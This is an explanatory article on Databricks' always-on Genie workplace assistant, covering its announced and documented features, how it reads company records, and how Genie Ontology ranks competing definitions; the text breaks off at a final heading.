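# Databricks' always-on Genie, the AI assistant that follows an office worker's day

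## What did Databricks release in November 2026?

On 11 November 2026 Databricks announced an always-on version of Genie, its AI assistant for office workers. It runs continuously in the background and raises matters with its user without waiting for a question. Databricks is a San Francisco company whose software stores, manages and analyses other companies' data. The new Genie is the latest in a line of products that began in 2024 as a way to ask a database questions in plain language.

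In the press release *Databricks Launches New Always-on Genie*, Databricks (2026) presented a "second-generation" assistant that works autonomously, manages long-running jobs and brings decisions to people through a new priority inbox and by email. "The agents are running in the background all the time," Ali Ghodsi, the company's chief executive and cofounder, told Fortune before the announcement. In the Fortune report, *Databricks' new Genie tool is the latest sign of the AI industry's full court press*, Oreskovic (2026) described the new Genie as shadowing an office worker through the day, making suggestions and fetching information relevant to whatever is going on.

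Fortune and Databricks describe Genie slightly differently. Oreskovic's word in Fortune, "shadowing", suggests an assistant that watches a person. In its summary, Databricks describes an assistant that moves work forward on its own and turns to a person when something needs deciding.

Both accounts also present Genie Ontology alongside the new assistant. It is an automatically updated map of a company's data, terms, people and projects, which Genie uses for context. Databricks had launched it in June, though a reader of either account could mistake it for a November product.

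### What Databricks sells, and the terms it uses

A large company keeps its sales records in one system, its payroll in another and its stock levels in a third. Databricks sells a platform that brings these records together, with tools to query and chart them, control who can see them and build software on them. In June, Databricks (2026) counted more than 20,000 customer organisations, including Mastercard and Unilever. Oreskovic reported that investors valued the company at $190 billion in August.

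The people who work directly in a system like this are mostly engineers and analysts. Genie is for everyone else whose job is mainly handling information, such as managers, accountants and salespeople. The industry calls all of them, including analysts, knowledge workers.

Most of them can't query the database themselves because they don't know SQL, the standard language for doing so. An SQL query specifies which tables to read, which columns to show, which rows to keep and how to add them up. To find last month's best-selling product, a manager has to know both SQL and the layout of the tables, or ask a colleague who does.

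Databricks describes the new Genie as an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over several steps instead of only answering a question. Genie needs connectors to reach beyond the database. These are links that let it read from other applications, such as Slack or Google Drive, and sometimes act in them. Many of Genie's connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI systems use outside tools and data. With MCP, software makers don't have to build a separate link for every AI product.

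### From question box to agent

Databricks (2024) launched the first Genie on 12 June 2024 as half of a product named AI/BI. BI stands for business intelligence, which means reports and charts about how a company is doing. The other half was a tool for building dashboards. In Genie, a user typed a question, read the answer and typed a follow-up.

Genie still uses the basic mechanism described in Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts*. Someone who knows the data first picks the tables, writes a few sample queries and adds notes on what the company's terms mean. When a colleague asks a question, Genie selects the table names, column descriptions and sample queries that seem relevant and uses them to write an SQL query. It returns the result along with the query. If it cannot produce an answer, it may ask the user to clarify. In the documentation's example, a sales manager at a bakery wants to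 track the top-selling product over time and gets a chart. The queries are always read-only, so a bad one cannot alter the bakery's records, though it can still mislead the manager.

Databricks later added a mode that plans an investigation, runs several queries, revises the plan based on each result and writes a report with citations. This mode was already an agent in the sense above, but it started only when someone asked it something and stopped once it had answered.

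Separately, the company built Databricks One, a simplified entrance to its platform for people who are not data specialists. Forrester's *Beyond The Lakehouse* described a familiar search bar where these users could find answers. The research firm saw the potential in software that went further by suggesting or taking the next action, for instance by turning search results into slides for a board meeting.

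On 11 March 2026, Databricks launched Genie Code, an autonomous agent for data teams that builds data pipelines (the automated routines that move and clean data), tracks down failures and maintains systems already in use (Databricks, 2026). Its users are specialists, so it is relevant here mainly because it was the first Genie product that Databricks marketed as able to do the work itself.

Databricks made the same promise to business users on 16 June, when it launched Genie One and Genie Ontology at its annual conference. The earlier Genie had answered questions about data held in Databricks. Genie One could also draw on connected applications, and Databricks advertised it as a "coworker" that writes documents and reports, runs tasks on a schedule, raises alerts and acts in other software. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks’ new agentic coworker Genie One brings AI automation to every part of the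 business* (2026) likewise distinguished the original Genie, which searched data for answers, from the new one, which acts on workers' behalf. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, an analyst firm, told SiliconANGLE that Databricks was moving beyond the data layer it is known for.

Databricks had already used much of November's vocabulary in June. The June press release offered alerts for "always-on monitoring" and introduced Genie ZeroOps, a background agent that monitors data pipelines and proposes repairs. *Introducing Genie One, Genie Agents, and Genie Ontology*, the blog post by Sundell, Wong and Georis that accompanied the launch, described agents that complete multi-step work without oversight. Its example for Genie One was a sales leader who asks for a daily brief on customer meetings, compiled from calendar, email and sales data.

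In June, the sales leader had to think of the brief, ask for it and set the schedule. Databricks says the always-on Genie released in November identifies what deserves the leader's attention and puts it in the inbox without being asked. Doing that reliably is much harder than running a report at eight every morning, because nobody has told the system what counts as important.

### Sorting out the names

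Databricks has renamed nearly everything in this family at least once and has numbered the generations inconsistently, so dates are a safer way to identify versions. In June the company used "first generation" for the Genie that only answered questions about data in Databricks, which would make Genie One the second. In November it called the always-on version "second-generation", which leaves Genie One as it stood between June and November without a clear number.

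Genie One is the successor to Databricks One. Databricks markets it as a coworker, while the product's documentation, *Genie One*, describes it as a simplified interface that gives business users a single entry point to dashboards, data and chat. Both descriptions are fair, since the assistant is part of the interface.

Genie Agents, formerly called Genie Spaces, are chat set-ups that a specialist prepares for one topic, such as the bakery's sales. Customers had made more than a million of them by June, according to Sundell and colleagues. An employee using Genie One may get an answer from one of these agents without choosing that agent. The always-on Genie is different from these, although Databricks also calls it an "agent".

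Databricks' controls around Genie include Unity Catalog, which records data assets and who may use them, and Unity Gateway (formerly Unity AI Gateway), which controls the models, tools and spending of AI agents.

### What customers could use by late November

On 11 November, Databricks published a second text, a blog post called *Genie One* (2026) and subtitled "The AI cowork home for everyone". Its summary lists company-wide search, organisational directories, artifacts, an autonomous agent, actions through MCP and shareable skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of task. Customers had used some of these features for months, while others had only just appeared.

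Databricks' *AI/BI and Genie One release notes 2026* (2026) give a date for each feature and a label for each unfinished one. A beta is an early version, which an administrator usually has to switch on. Public Preview is a later stage, open to customers generally but still short of a finished release. Private preview is limited to customers the company has let in. General availability means the finished product. The French edition, Databricks' *Notes de version AI/BI et Genie One 2026* (2026), continues the entries to 20 November.

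| Feature | First announced or released | Status on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Always-on agent and priority inbox | 11 November | Announced; no entry in the November release notes |
| Organisational directories | 11 November | Announced; no entry in the November release notes |
| Artifacts, including slide decks | 16 June | Beta since 12 November |
| Genie One as Chrome's new-tab page | 12 November | Beta |
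| Genie One desktop app | 27 August, as a beta for macOS | Generally available on macOS since 12 November; beta on Windows |
| Sharing skills with colleagues | 16 June | Beta since October |
| Connectors for Gmail, Slack, Microsoft 365 and others | 16 June | Generally available since 10 September |
| Genie Ontology | 16 June | Public Preview; on by default since 6 August |
| Scheduled tasks | 16 June | In use; able to email colleagues since 12 November |

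On 12 November, a day after the announcement, Databricks posted entries covering the macOS app, artifacts, the Chrome page and a number of small improvements. Artifacts, which are in beta, are slide decks and other visual pages that Genie One builds from company data, including the kind of board-meeting slides that Forrester had imagined. None of these entries describes an agent that works unprompted. The closest feature is the alerts added to the Android app on 19 November for long-running prompts and scheduled tasks, both of which a user has to start.

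On 22 November, Databricks' overview page for Genie One listed chat, search, documents, scheduled tasks, memory and the various apps, with beta labels where they applied. It, too, did not list an always-on agent or a priority inbox.

The safest description, as of late November, is that Databricks had announced the always-on Genie but had not yet documented it as something an ordinary customer could switch on. A working version almost certainly existed, since Ghodsi told Oreskovic he used it "every day". But he spoke of customers in the future tense, saying that lots of companies "will use this". The summary of the press release repeatedly uses the word "new" but gives no label such as beta or general availability. All of this would fit either a private preview or a gradual release that the documentation had not caught up with, since Databricks warns that new features can take a week or more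 to reach an account.

A delay of this kind would be normal for Genie. In its June press release, Databricks offered action "anywhere with MCP tools", but Genie One could not make changes in other software through MCP until 13 August, eight weeks later, and then only in beta. Databricks also announced Artifacts in June, but they took almost five months to reach beta. Genie Ontology, which Databricks had placed at the core of the Genie family, became the default setting in August but was still in Public Preview in the autumn. The mobile app was a milder case. Databricks declared it "now available" on 16 June, but Microsoft's *AI/BI and Genie One release notes 2026* (2026), which covers Databricks on Microsoft's cloud, lists it as in Public Preview from 15 June.

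Between June and November, Databricks released most of the parts that an always-on assistant would need. The September connectors gave Genie One access to email, calendars and chat, with each employee signing in individually. Memory, generally available since 29 September, lets it keep facts a user has given it, such as a preferred report layout. From October it could run code in an isolated environment (in beta) and reuse findings from an earlier investigation. Databricks released each of these as a separate improvement to an assistant that people consult. The always-on Genie may not be built from exactly these parts, but Databricks is unlikely to have built them all a second time.

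## What does it mean that Genie "shadows" a workday?

Databricks' documentation suggests that Genie follows a worker through records of their work: emails, calendar entries, chat messages, documents, database tables and the person's earlier conversations with Genie. The documentation describes no feature that captures the screen, logs keystrokes or listens to calls. As of late November, however, it covers Genie One, which customers were already using, and not the always-on agent that Databricks announced on 11 November. It is therefore good evidence about Genie One but weaker evidence about the always-on agent.

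Oreskovic wrote in Fortune that the new Genie, while shadowing a worker, responds to "whatever is happening". That probably means whatever turns up in a system that Genie can read. Taken literally, the phrase would also include phone calls and corridor conversations, but Databricks promised something narrower, an agent that handles long jobs and puts decisions in an inbox. Software can do that without observing the worker, by checking the company's systems and reporting what it finds.

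Ghodsi showed a TechCrunch reporter his own working copy of Genie. The reporter's account appeared in Ukrainian under the name of Сизов (2026), as *ШІ агент Databricks розповідає генеральному директору Алі Годсі неприховану правду*. Genie had analysed the parts of a staff survey where Databricks scored badly and helped Ghodsi assess and reject the remedies that some managers proposed. It had also summarised a big sales pitch that went wrong, including the features the prospective customer wanted before it would buy, and reviewed his past appearances to prepare him for a podcast interview.

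All of these jobs require access to records but not a view of Ghodsi's screen. Records can still be revealing. Ghodsi learned about a disastrous pitch from Genie's summary, a story few salespeople at Databricks, which has 12,000 employees, would volunteer to the chief executive.

### What Genie can read

Genie One's broadest access is to the company's own data. According to Databricks' *Use Genie One*, each SQL query runs with the permissions of the employee who asked the question, so a regional manager who cannot open the payroll table cannot reach it through Genie either. Once an administrator connects a source of staff data, employees can also browse an organisation chart and their colleagues' profiles.

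Genie can get material from outside Databricks in two ways, according to a late-November edition of Databricks' *Chat in Genie One*. An administrator can index whole sources such as Google Drive, Jira (which tracks tasks and faults) and Confluence (where teams keep shared notes) for the entire company. Each employee can also use a personal login to connect applications such as Gmail and Slack, which Genie then searches live. Databricks recommends using both methods.

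An index is a searchable catalogue that software prepares in advance. A live connection lets Genie read an application's current contents, but only when something triggers a search. This limits an assistant that is supposed to respond to events. An email from an important customer can sit in a connected Gmail account all morning, and no documented feature makes Genie open it until the employee asks a question or a scheduled task runs.

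Databricks uses some of people's activity to predict what they may want, but the activity it describes takes place inside Databricks. The "For you" section of the Genie One home page recommends items that the employee has recently opened or starred, that colleagues have recently shared, or that are popular with similar users. The home page can also suggest questions. According to an early-November edition of Databricks' *Chat in Genie One*, Genie generates these from the tables, dashboards, Genie Agents and notebooks that the person often uses, has recently viewed or has marked as favourites. For this, it uses only their names, types and similar descriptions, not their contents. The feature is in beta, and an administrator has to turn it on.

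These suggestions are the closest thing in the documentation to following someone's day. They might reflect that a manager keeps going back to the same sales dashboard, but would not reflect the hour she spent in a spreadsheet on her own laptop.

If Genie did record screens, it would most naturally do so through the desktop app, since an ordinary web page cannot capture the rest of a computer's screen unless the user shares it. Databricks' *Use Genie One on desktop* lists the app's differences from the browser version: navigation buttons, automatic updates, the interface language, link handling and, on a Mac, a badge counting threads with unread messages. Nothing on the list involves watching the screen or keyboard, and a user installs the app by opening the installer and signing in.

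Databricks does not describe Genie One's Chrome extension or voice input as monitoring users, though both might look like surveillance. The extension puts Genie One's home page in every new browser tab, and in the release notes Databricks describes only that page and what users can do from it, such as asking a question or searching connected tools. Voice input, which Databricks made generally available on 19 November, turns prompts that users dictate into text, which is very different from leaving a microphone open through a meeting.

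The feature list doesn't guarantee that Genie has no screen capture, and Databricks could add it later. But recording employees' screens would require permissions from the operating system and probably a long review by the employer's lawyers, so the manual would probably mention it.

### What sets Genie working

A language model does nothing between requests, so an "always-on" assistant needs other software to call the model. The important question is what triggers those calls.

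Often the user starts the work. A worker can give Genie One a long job, put the phone away while the job runs in the background, and get a notification when the result is ready. This is at least part of what Databricks means by "long-running work".

Scheduled tasks also need a person to set them up, but only once. In Databricks' example, a shop manager asks for a daily briefing on new customer reviews. Genie may ask what time to send it and which location to cover, and then saves the task. The user can also fill in a form with a title, instructions, connections, a schedule and a time zone. At the scheduled time, Genie carries out the instructions, posts the result in a chat thread and emails it with any charts and a PDF. Since 20 August, Genie has also looked up earlier runs each time it runs a task, which keeps the reports consistent.

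In *Beyond answers*, a blog post on new Genie One features, Georis, Nadas and Sundell advised customers to start with one recurring job that takes a team significant time, such as a weekly report or a meeting brief. Scheduled tasks suit this work well because the user knows in advance what to ask for and when the answer will be useful.

An alert should stay silent until a condition holds, such as sales falling below a set level. Databricks promised alerts at Genie One's launch in June, but its index of features on 23 November does not include them. A scheduled task is a poor substitute because, according to Databricks, Genie sends an email when a task runs. A manager who schedules a daily check for falling orders should therefore expect daily emails, even when orders are fine, and may well stop opening them after a few weeks.

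The remaining trigger is an event, such as a new email or a change in a customer's record. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* already describes tasks that start at a set time or when a condition is met, such as an email arriving. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* covers tasks that monitor for changes and respond to certain events. Databricks documents only time-based schedules for Genie One.

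To raise matters that nobody asked about, the always-on Genie must have something other than a user's question to prompt it. Databricks could have connected it to events, so that a new email triggers a check within moments, or set it to look through a user's sources at frequent intervals. With hourly checks, an urgent message might wait almost an hour, and every check would use computing power, even on a quiet day. Event triggers respond faster, but they need a working link to each application and don't help detect gradual changes, such as a customer who orders slightly less every week. A good assistant probably needs both event triggers and regular checks.

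### What Genie remembers about its user

Background work is more useful when the software has information about its user, and Genie One gets some of this from its memory feature. If a user asks it to remember that she reports revenue in dollars and that her financial year starts in February, Genie will apply both facts in later conversations. It can also suggest a memory when a request contains something that seems worth keeping, which the user then approves, changes or rejects.

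Memories are private to the user. Genie cites each memory it applies, so a user who gets a strange answer can see whether an old instruction caused it. The user can rate the memory, or tell Genie to correct or delete it.

Users have less choice about whether Genie recalls past conversations. Databricks describes this feature as always available, with no setup. Genie automatically draws on earlier chats when they seem relevant and links to the ones it has used. If a manager discusses a difficult customer with Genie in August, that conversation may shape an answer in November, even if the manager never asked Genie to remember it. Genie refers only to the user's own conversations, not to colleagues'. It can also answer faster when a question resembles an old one, because it reuses the earlier context.

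Much of Genie One's information about a person's preferences comes from what that person has typed into it, which is different from learning by observation. Genie will therefore have much more information about a talkative user than about one who consults it twice a month. If the always-on version relies on the same memory, its first suggestions to the infrequent user may be fairly generic.

### Choosing what deserves attention

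This is the hardest part of the job, and Databricks has documented the least about it. The company calls the inbox a "priority" inbox, so something must rank or at least filter its items. Features in other Genie products suggest how that might work.

Genie ZeroOps, the background agent for data teams that Databricks introduced in June, already had an inbox. Pulse 2.0's *Databricks Introduces Genie ZeroOps For Data And AI Operations* explains that users choose which assets the agent monitors and what it may do. The inbox lists problems in order of severity, each with an analysis of the cause and a proposed fix, and the agent applies nothing to a live system without approval. The always-on Genie's inbox sounds like the same idea for office workers.

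But severity is much easier to judge in a data pipeline than in a sales manager's work. The pipeline has either delivered last night's sales figures or it hasn't, and the engineers can usually work out which reports depend on them. A sales manager who sees an order shrink by a third may not know whether the customer is leaving, has a full warehouse, or usually orders less in August.

Dashboards offer another precedent. Since September, Genie has generated key insights for each page of a dashboard, with a badge that appears only when there are new ones. A beta feature from October lets viewers ask for a summary of notable findings, such as trends and outliers. An outlier is a value far from the others, and software can find one without understanding the business. For example, a bakery's sales on Christmas, when the shop is shut, would be an outlier, but the manager doesn't need an alert about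 it. To leave it out, Genie needs information about the closure, which is the sort of context that Genie Ontology is supposed to supply.

Even a fairly accurate filter can fill an inbox with false alarms, because most things on most days don't need attention. Suppose a manager has 200 customers and two of them need a call today. If Genie flags both but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 198, the inbox holds about twelve items, and only two are worth opening. If it wrongly flags just 1%, the inbox holds about four items, and half are useful. The manager would probably put up with the second inbox but abandon the first, although both filters are right at least 95% of the time.

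Databricks could make the filter stricter, but then it would miss more of the customers who do need a call. These omissions are also hard for users to notice because, unlike a pointless item, a missed one never appears in the inbox.

### From a message to a decision

Databricks advertised two channels in November, the priority inbox and email. The documented product also has more ordinary ones. Results from scheduled tasks arrive in a chat thread and by email, and the mobile app can send notifications, on iPhones since September and on Android since November. On a Mac, the badge on the app's icon shows the number of threads with unread messages. That count doesn't distinguish news of a lost customer from a routine weekly report, a problem the priority inbox is presumably meant to solve.

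Each run of a scheduled task opens in a chat thread, where the user can check the sources and ask a follow-up question. Genie One can also act in connected applications. Georis and colleagues gave examples such as commenting on a ticket, creating a document and sending an email.

Whether Genie asks before each action is a separate question, and it matters more when Genie works in the background. Databricks always keeps automatic approval on in scheduled runs of Genie Code, its assistant for data specialists, because the user isn't there to approve actions.

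"Bringing a decision" to someone ought to mean more than sending a notification. A manager who reads that an order has fallen still has to find out why and work out what to do. If the always-on Genie follows the pattern of ZeroOps, it would give her a likely cause and a proposed response, which she could accept, change or ignore. This would save her a lot of time if the analysis is sound, but it would also make a bad analysis easier to accept, since most of the thinking would appear to have been done already.

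### A sales manager's day, hour by hour

The table below describes an invented workday for a bakery sales manager who has connected her email and calendar to Genie. The last column shows which features Databricks has documented and which it has only advertised.

| Time | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Genie emails the manager a brief on the day's customer meetings, using her calendar, email and sales tables. She scheduled it last month. | Documented |
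| 09:00 | She opens a new browser tab, and Genie's home page suggests a question about the pastry dashboard, which she uses often. | Documented; both features in beta |
| 10:00 | A supermarket buyer tells her by phone that he may halve his order. Genie does not hear the call. | Databricks documents no way for Genie to listen |
| 11:00 | The buyer confirms the cut by email. Genie finds the message unprompted, looks up his past orders and puts the matter in her priority inbox. | Only advertised |
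| 12:00 | She asks what the cut will do to this quarter's revenue. Genie applies her saved note about when the financial year starts. | Documented |
| 13:00 | She asks for a comparison of all the supermarket customers and goes to lunch. Her Android phone notifies her when it is ready. | Documented; notifications in Public Preview |
| 14:00 | She asks about the buyer's earlier complaints. Genie draws on a chat from August and links to it. | Documented |
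| 15:00 | At her request, Genie writes to the production manager about baking fewer loaves, and she approves the email before it goes. | Documented |
| 16:00 | Genie suggests, unprompted, that she offer the spare loaves to a hotel that enquired in October, and asks her to decide. | Only advertised |
| 17:00 | She schedules a weekly check on supermarket orders, with a copy to the production manager. | Documented; copies to colleagues since 12 November |

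Only the 11:00 and 16:00 entries would justify the word "shadowing", and an outsider has to rely on Databricks' account of them. The other entries describe a capable assistant that waits for instructions.

Genie's documented features could have partly helped the manager. If she had scheduled a midday search of her email for changes to orders, Genie would have found the buyer's message an hour late. But she would have had to foresee the problem, and the always-on version is appealing because she wouldn't need to. The hotel case is harder still because it requires connecting a cancelled order with an enquiry from the month before. A scheduled task won't make that connection unless the person who set it up already had it in mind.

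Genie may also learn what was said in the 10:00 phone call. It has no documented means of listening to the call, but the manager may type up her notes afterwards, or the bakery's phone system may save a transcript to a shared drive. If Genie can search that drive, it can read the transcript. How closely Genie follows a person therefore depends heavily on how much of the day other office software records.

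### Software that does record

Microsoft's Recall is the best-known product of the other kind. It saves images of a computer's screen at short intervals so that the user can search for something they saw earlier. After a long delay over privacy and security objections, Microsoft began a general release in April 2025 on Windows machines called Copilot+ PCs. Users have to switch the feature on. Despite the name, it has little in common with Genie's recall of past conversations, which covers only what a person and Genie have written to each other.

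A screen recorder captures material that Genie would miss, including work in applications without a connector. It also captures much that is unrelated to work, such as a message from a spouse or a bank balance. Genie starts from the company's own systems and the accounts an employee has connected. It misses anything nobody has saved, but it can find an order in the database that has never appeared on the manager's screen.

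Some of Genie's competitors go further by capturing sound. Glean, a company that sells workplace search, has a desktop app that captures a Mac's system audio to produce meeting notes. The day before Databricks' announcement, Anthropic released a feature that lets its Claude models join video calls, listen, and start on the resulting work during the conversation. Either product could have been used on the bakery's call with the buyer if the call had taken place online. Databricks may not need to build an equivalent, because customers can connect Glean to Genie One as an outside source.

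## How does Genie learn how a company works?

Genie can read a company's records without being able to interpret them. For example, a bakery's tables may show that a supermarket has halved its order, but whether that matters depends on what the bakery counts as a lost customer and whether the supermarket does the same every November. To provide this context, Databricks uses Genie Ontology, which collects definitions and rules from employees' past work, ranks those that conflict, and gives Genie the highest-ranking ones when someone asks a question.

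### The argument about context

Programming is the job that AI has changed most. In June, Databricks attributed this to source code, which keeps all the context an engineer needs in one place and in a form that agents can read. In sales and finance departments, the context is scattered across dashboards, wikis, tickets and chat threads, and much of what matters exists only in people's heads. An AI system that lacks this context guesses, and its guess can look as confident as a correct answer.

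*Agents on Databricks*, an article by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, gives the example of an agent that has to report last quarter's revenue. The company has 47 tables with "revenue" in their names. The agent must pick one and decide whether revenue means sales booked, invoices sent or income that the accountants have recognised, and it will produce a number whatever it decides.

The argument is mostly convincing, though it overstates how much context code provides. Source code shows what a program does but often not why, and programmers also rely on things their colleagues never wrote down. Databricks leaves out another advantage of programming, that an agent can run the code. A faulty program often crashes or fails a test, and the agent can read the error and try again. But a revenue query on the wrong table runs without an error and returns a plausible figure. Better context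 should make such mistakes rarer, but the remaining ones will be just as hard to spot.

Ghodsi told Databricks' June conference that he would not claim to have "completely solved context", according to TechTarget's *Databricks intros new Genie, data management tools to aid AI*.

### From an old query to a snippet

Databricks' documentation, *Genie Ontology*, divides the ontology into modeled knowledge, which people define deliberately, and learned knowledge, which Genie extracts from their work. Genie stores learned knowledge as snippets. A snippet might define a metric, such as counting an "active user" only once across all platforms. It might also identify the best source for revenue questions or contain a rule, such as counting a "qualified lead" only after the customer has booked a demo.

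Suppose that an analyst at the bakery once wrote this query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= current_date() - INTERVAL 90 DAYS
```

Suppose an analyst saves a query under the name "active customers", and it counts the different customers in the orders table with an order date in the last 90 days. Software could extract the snippet "an active customer is one who has ordered in the last 90 days" from it. Databricks has not published how it does this, but a language model could do it easily.

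Databricks' announcements and its documentation list different sources for snippets. In June, Sundell and colleagues listed tables, queries, dashboards, pipelines and connected apps, and the press release added files, tickets, chats and meetings. The documentation lists metric views (official definitions of a company's metrics), dashboards, SQL queries, Genie Agents and a beta feature that imports definitions from reporting tools such as Microsoft's Power BI. Since 22 October, Databricks has also extracted snippets from queries that outside tools run on its platform. One such tool is dbt, which many data teams use to turn raw records into clean tables.

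The documented list doesn't include chats or tickets, though it may be incomplete. Genie One can search a user's connected Slack account to answer a question, but that is different from extracting rules that apply to the whole company. If a bakery settles its definitions in Slack, the ontology may not pick them up.

Learning from queries has an advantage over reading a manual, because queries can contain rules that nobody thought to write down. If every analyst at the bakery excludes customer number 1, which is a test account, hundreds of queries will show the exclusion even if it isn't documented. Similarly, sales reports that always leave out Christmas Day could help Genie avoid a false alarm about the closed shop. But Genie might not learn the reason for either habit, so it could keep excluding customer number 1 after the bakery had given that number to a real café.

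### Linking the snippets

Genie organises the snippets into a graph, a set of linked items. According to Sundell and colleagues, the links connect concepts, metrics, tables and teams. At the bakery, the term "active customer" might link to a metric, the metric to the orders table, and the table to the team that maintains it. When a manager asks about active customers, Genie can follow these links to the right data.

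In computer science, "ontology" usually has a stricter meaning. It is a formal statement of what kinds of things exist and how they relate, which software can use to draw conclusions. If every wholesaler is a customer and Smith's is a wholesaler, the software can infer that Smith's is a customer. In *Genie Ontology*, a post on Databricks' community forum, ali_lmalki asked about the drawbacks of building an ontology automatically. Lu Wang, a Databricks employee, replied that the company internally positioned Genie Ontology as "not a full formal/queryable ontology today".

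theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, placed Databricks at around levels 5 to 6 on its own scale. A level 5 system helps a company agree on which revenue figure to trust, which the firm called a big step but "largely descriptive". At level 6, software can reason about the connections between people, accounts and products, for instance to find out who could reach a particular investor.

In November, Databricks said the ontology covers how a company operates across "its data, people, and processes", but the documented snippets mostly concern data, such as how to count something or which source to use. Because the always-on Genie brings decisions to people, it also has to identify who may approve a discount, and none of the documented examples cover that.

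### Ranking by authority

Large companies usually have several definitions of the same term. Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told TechTarget that the hard part of letting everyone query their data has always been getting the system to understand what a company means by terms like "active customer". He thought business users could act on Genie's answers without checking them if Databricks had "genuinely cracked that".

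Genie gives each snippet an authority score. Sundell and colleagues named five factors:

- its origin, such as a dashboard or a query
- its author's authority
- how much use it gets
- its closeness to assets that are certified or popular
- its freshness

They compared the method to PageRank, which Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, developed in the 1990s to rank web pages. Atlan, which sells competing software, says Databricks' version is called OntoRank. It quotes Ken Wong, one of Sundell's coauthors, saying that PageRank ranked only web pages while OntoRank "ranks different types of data".

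PageRank gives a page p the score

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

N is the total number of pages. The sum covers every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. The constant d is usually 0.85, so each page passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to. The first term gives every page a small minimum score. Because the scores depend on one another, software starts with equal scores and recalculates them until they barely change. A page's final score is the share of time that someone would spend on it if they clicked links at random and occasionally jumped to a random page.

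A company could apply the same formula to its reports and definitions by treating each use of a definition as a link. Suppose a company has 20 such items. Its board report has a score of 0.30 and uses two definitions, so each of them gets 0.15/20 + 0.85 × 0.30/2 = 0.135. Another definition appears only in three reports that hardly anyone relies on, each of which scores 0.02 and uses no other definitions. It gets 0.15/20 + 0.85 × 0.06 = 0.0585, which is less than half the score of a definition used once, in the board report.

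The formula has no terms for who wrote a definition or how old it is, so Databricks must have added to it or borrowed only the general idea. The company has not published its own formula or the weights of the five factors.

### Three meanings of "active customer"

The answer can depend on the weights, as an example from the bakery shows. The table uses invented numbers and a simple weighted average, which is not Databricks' own method. Each definition gets a mark between 0 and 1 on each factor.

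| | Sales | Finance | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an active customer | Ordered in the last 90 days | Paid an invoice in the last 12 months | Opened a newsletter in the last 30 days |
| Where Genie found it | A popular dashboard | A query on a certified table | A trainee's new query |
| Number of active customers | 140 | 185 | 60 |
| Origin | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Author's authority | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
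| Use | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Closeness to certified assets | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Freshness | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| **Score with equal weights** | **0.64** | **0.60** | **0.36** |
| **Score with 40% on closeness, 15% on each other factor** | **0.58** | **0.65** | **0.32** |

With equal weights, Genie chooses the sales definition and reports 140 active customers. With more weight on closeness to certified assets, it chooses the finance definition and reports 185, even though the bakery's customers and records are the same. A company using Genie can't see the weights, so it can't predict which definition Genie will choose when two are this closely matched.

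Neither answer is wrong. A sales manager deciding whom to call probably wants the 90-day figure, while an accountant may want the 12-month one. Genie also considers how relevant each snippet is to the question, so a question about newsletters might well bring up the marketing definition. When the question gives no clue, the best reply is to ask which meaning the user wants. Databricks says Genie "might" do so if it can't resolve a conflict, but the scores in this example differ, so Genie may not detect one.

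### Turning the question into SQL

When the sales manager asks how many active customers the bakery has, Genie searches the ontology for relevant snippets, leaves out any from sources she isn't allowed to see, and chooses a definition of "active customer". It then has to write a query.

Databricks documents this step most fully for Genie Agents. It says they use the table descriptions and sample queries that a specialist supplies, along with sample values from some columns, declared relationships between tables, and the current conversation. Sample values help when a manager asks about Bavaria and the table stores the region as "BY". A declared relationship might show that the customer number in the orders table refers to a row in the customers table, so Genie can combine the two correctly. If the conversation gets too long, Genie drops the oldest parts.

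With the sales definition, Genie might write much the same query as the analyst did. The database counts the customers exactly and returns 140, so the model doesn't have to estimate the figure from scattered reports or do the sum itself. Genie then puts the figure into a sentence. This is what Databricks means when it says that Genie treats company data, "not documents or embeddings", as the ground truth. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The result still depends on the definition, and with finance's definition the database would return an equally exact count of 185.

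Genie Agents also offer a check called Inspect, which is in Public Preview. Genie reviews its first query and writes smaller ones to check details, such as whether a filter uses the right values or a date range covers the right days. If it finds a problem, it writes an improved query, compares the two and returns the better one. Inspect could catch a query that covered 60 days when the definition specified 90, but it is much less likely to detect that the manager needed a different definition.

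She can find that out by clicking the snippet under Genie's answer, which shows its description, author and source. If she sees it came from the sales dashboard, she can judge whether it suits her purpose. Databricks says the ontology makes Genie's answers considerably more accurate, but its published evidence is an internal benchmark of only 28 questions.

### When the popular definition is wrong

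The weakness of this method is that people can rely on a bad definition for years. "Popularity is not the truth," as Thoughtworks put it. Thomaz Rossito Neto, an architect at CI&T, a technology firm and Databricks partner, made the same point in ali_lmalki's thread. He added that whether a calculation is valid often depends on the code that prepared the data, which popularity does not measure. DataHub, which has a competing product, describes inferred context in *What Is Databricks Genie One, and Where Does It Fit* as "only as sound as the habits it learns from".

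Popularity is also weaker evidence inside a company than on the web. PageRank works because millions of people choose independently what to link to. An employee may use a dashboard only because a manager sent the link. Analysts also copy old queries to save time, so a mistaken query can look reliable because many people have reused it without checking it.

Genie could make this worse by feeding its own answers back into the ranking. Suppose 60 of the bakery's 100 reports use the sales definition and 40 use finance's. If employees then ask Genie to help with 50 more, and it picks the top-ranked definition every time, 110 of the 150 reports will use the sales definition. Its share will have risen from 60% to 73% without anyone checking whether it is right. Databricks could prevent this by giving less weight to work that Genie helped produce, but it has not said whether it does.

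New definitions have the opposite problem. Rossito Neto noted that a new company or dataset has no history of use, so he expected the ranking to depend on who created a definition and how recently. A corrected definition also starts without a history of use. Its recency counts in its favor, but the mistake it replaces may have been used for years.

Rossito Neto's biggest concern was that the ontology updates itself without showing what has changed. A manager might get 140 active customers in October and 185 in November only because Genie has switched from the sales definition to finance's. She could find the reason in the citations, but only by comparing them. Wang confirmed that customers could not review a full changelog of what the ontology had learned. Rossito Neto called this the main obstacle to adoption he heard about for regulated industries, where a company may have to show who approved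 a figure.

### What nobody has written down

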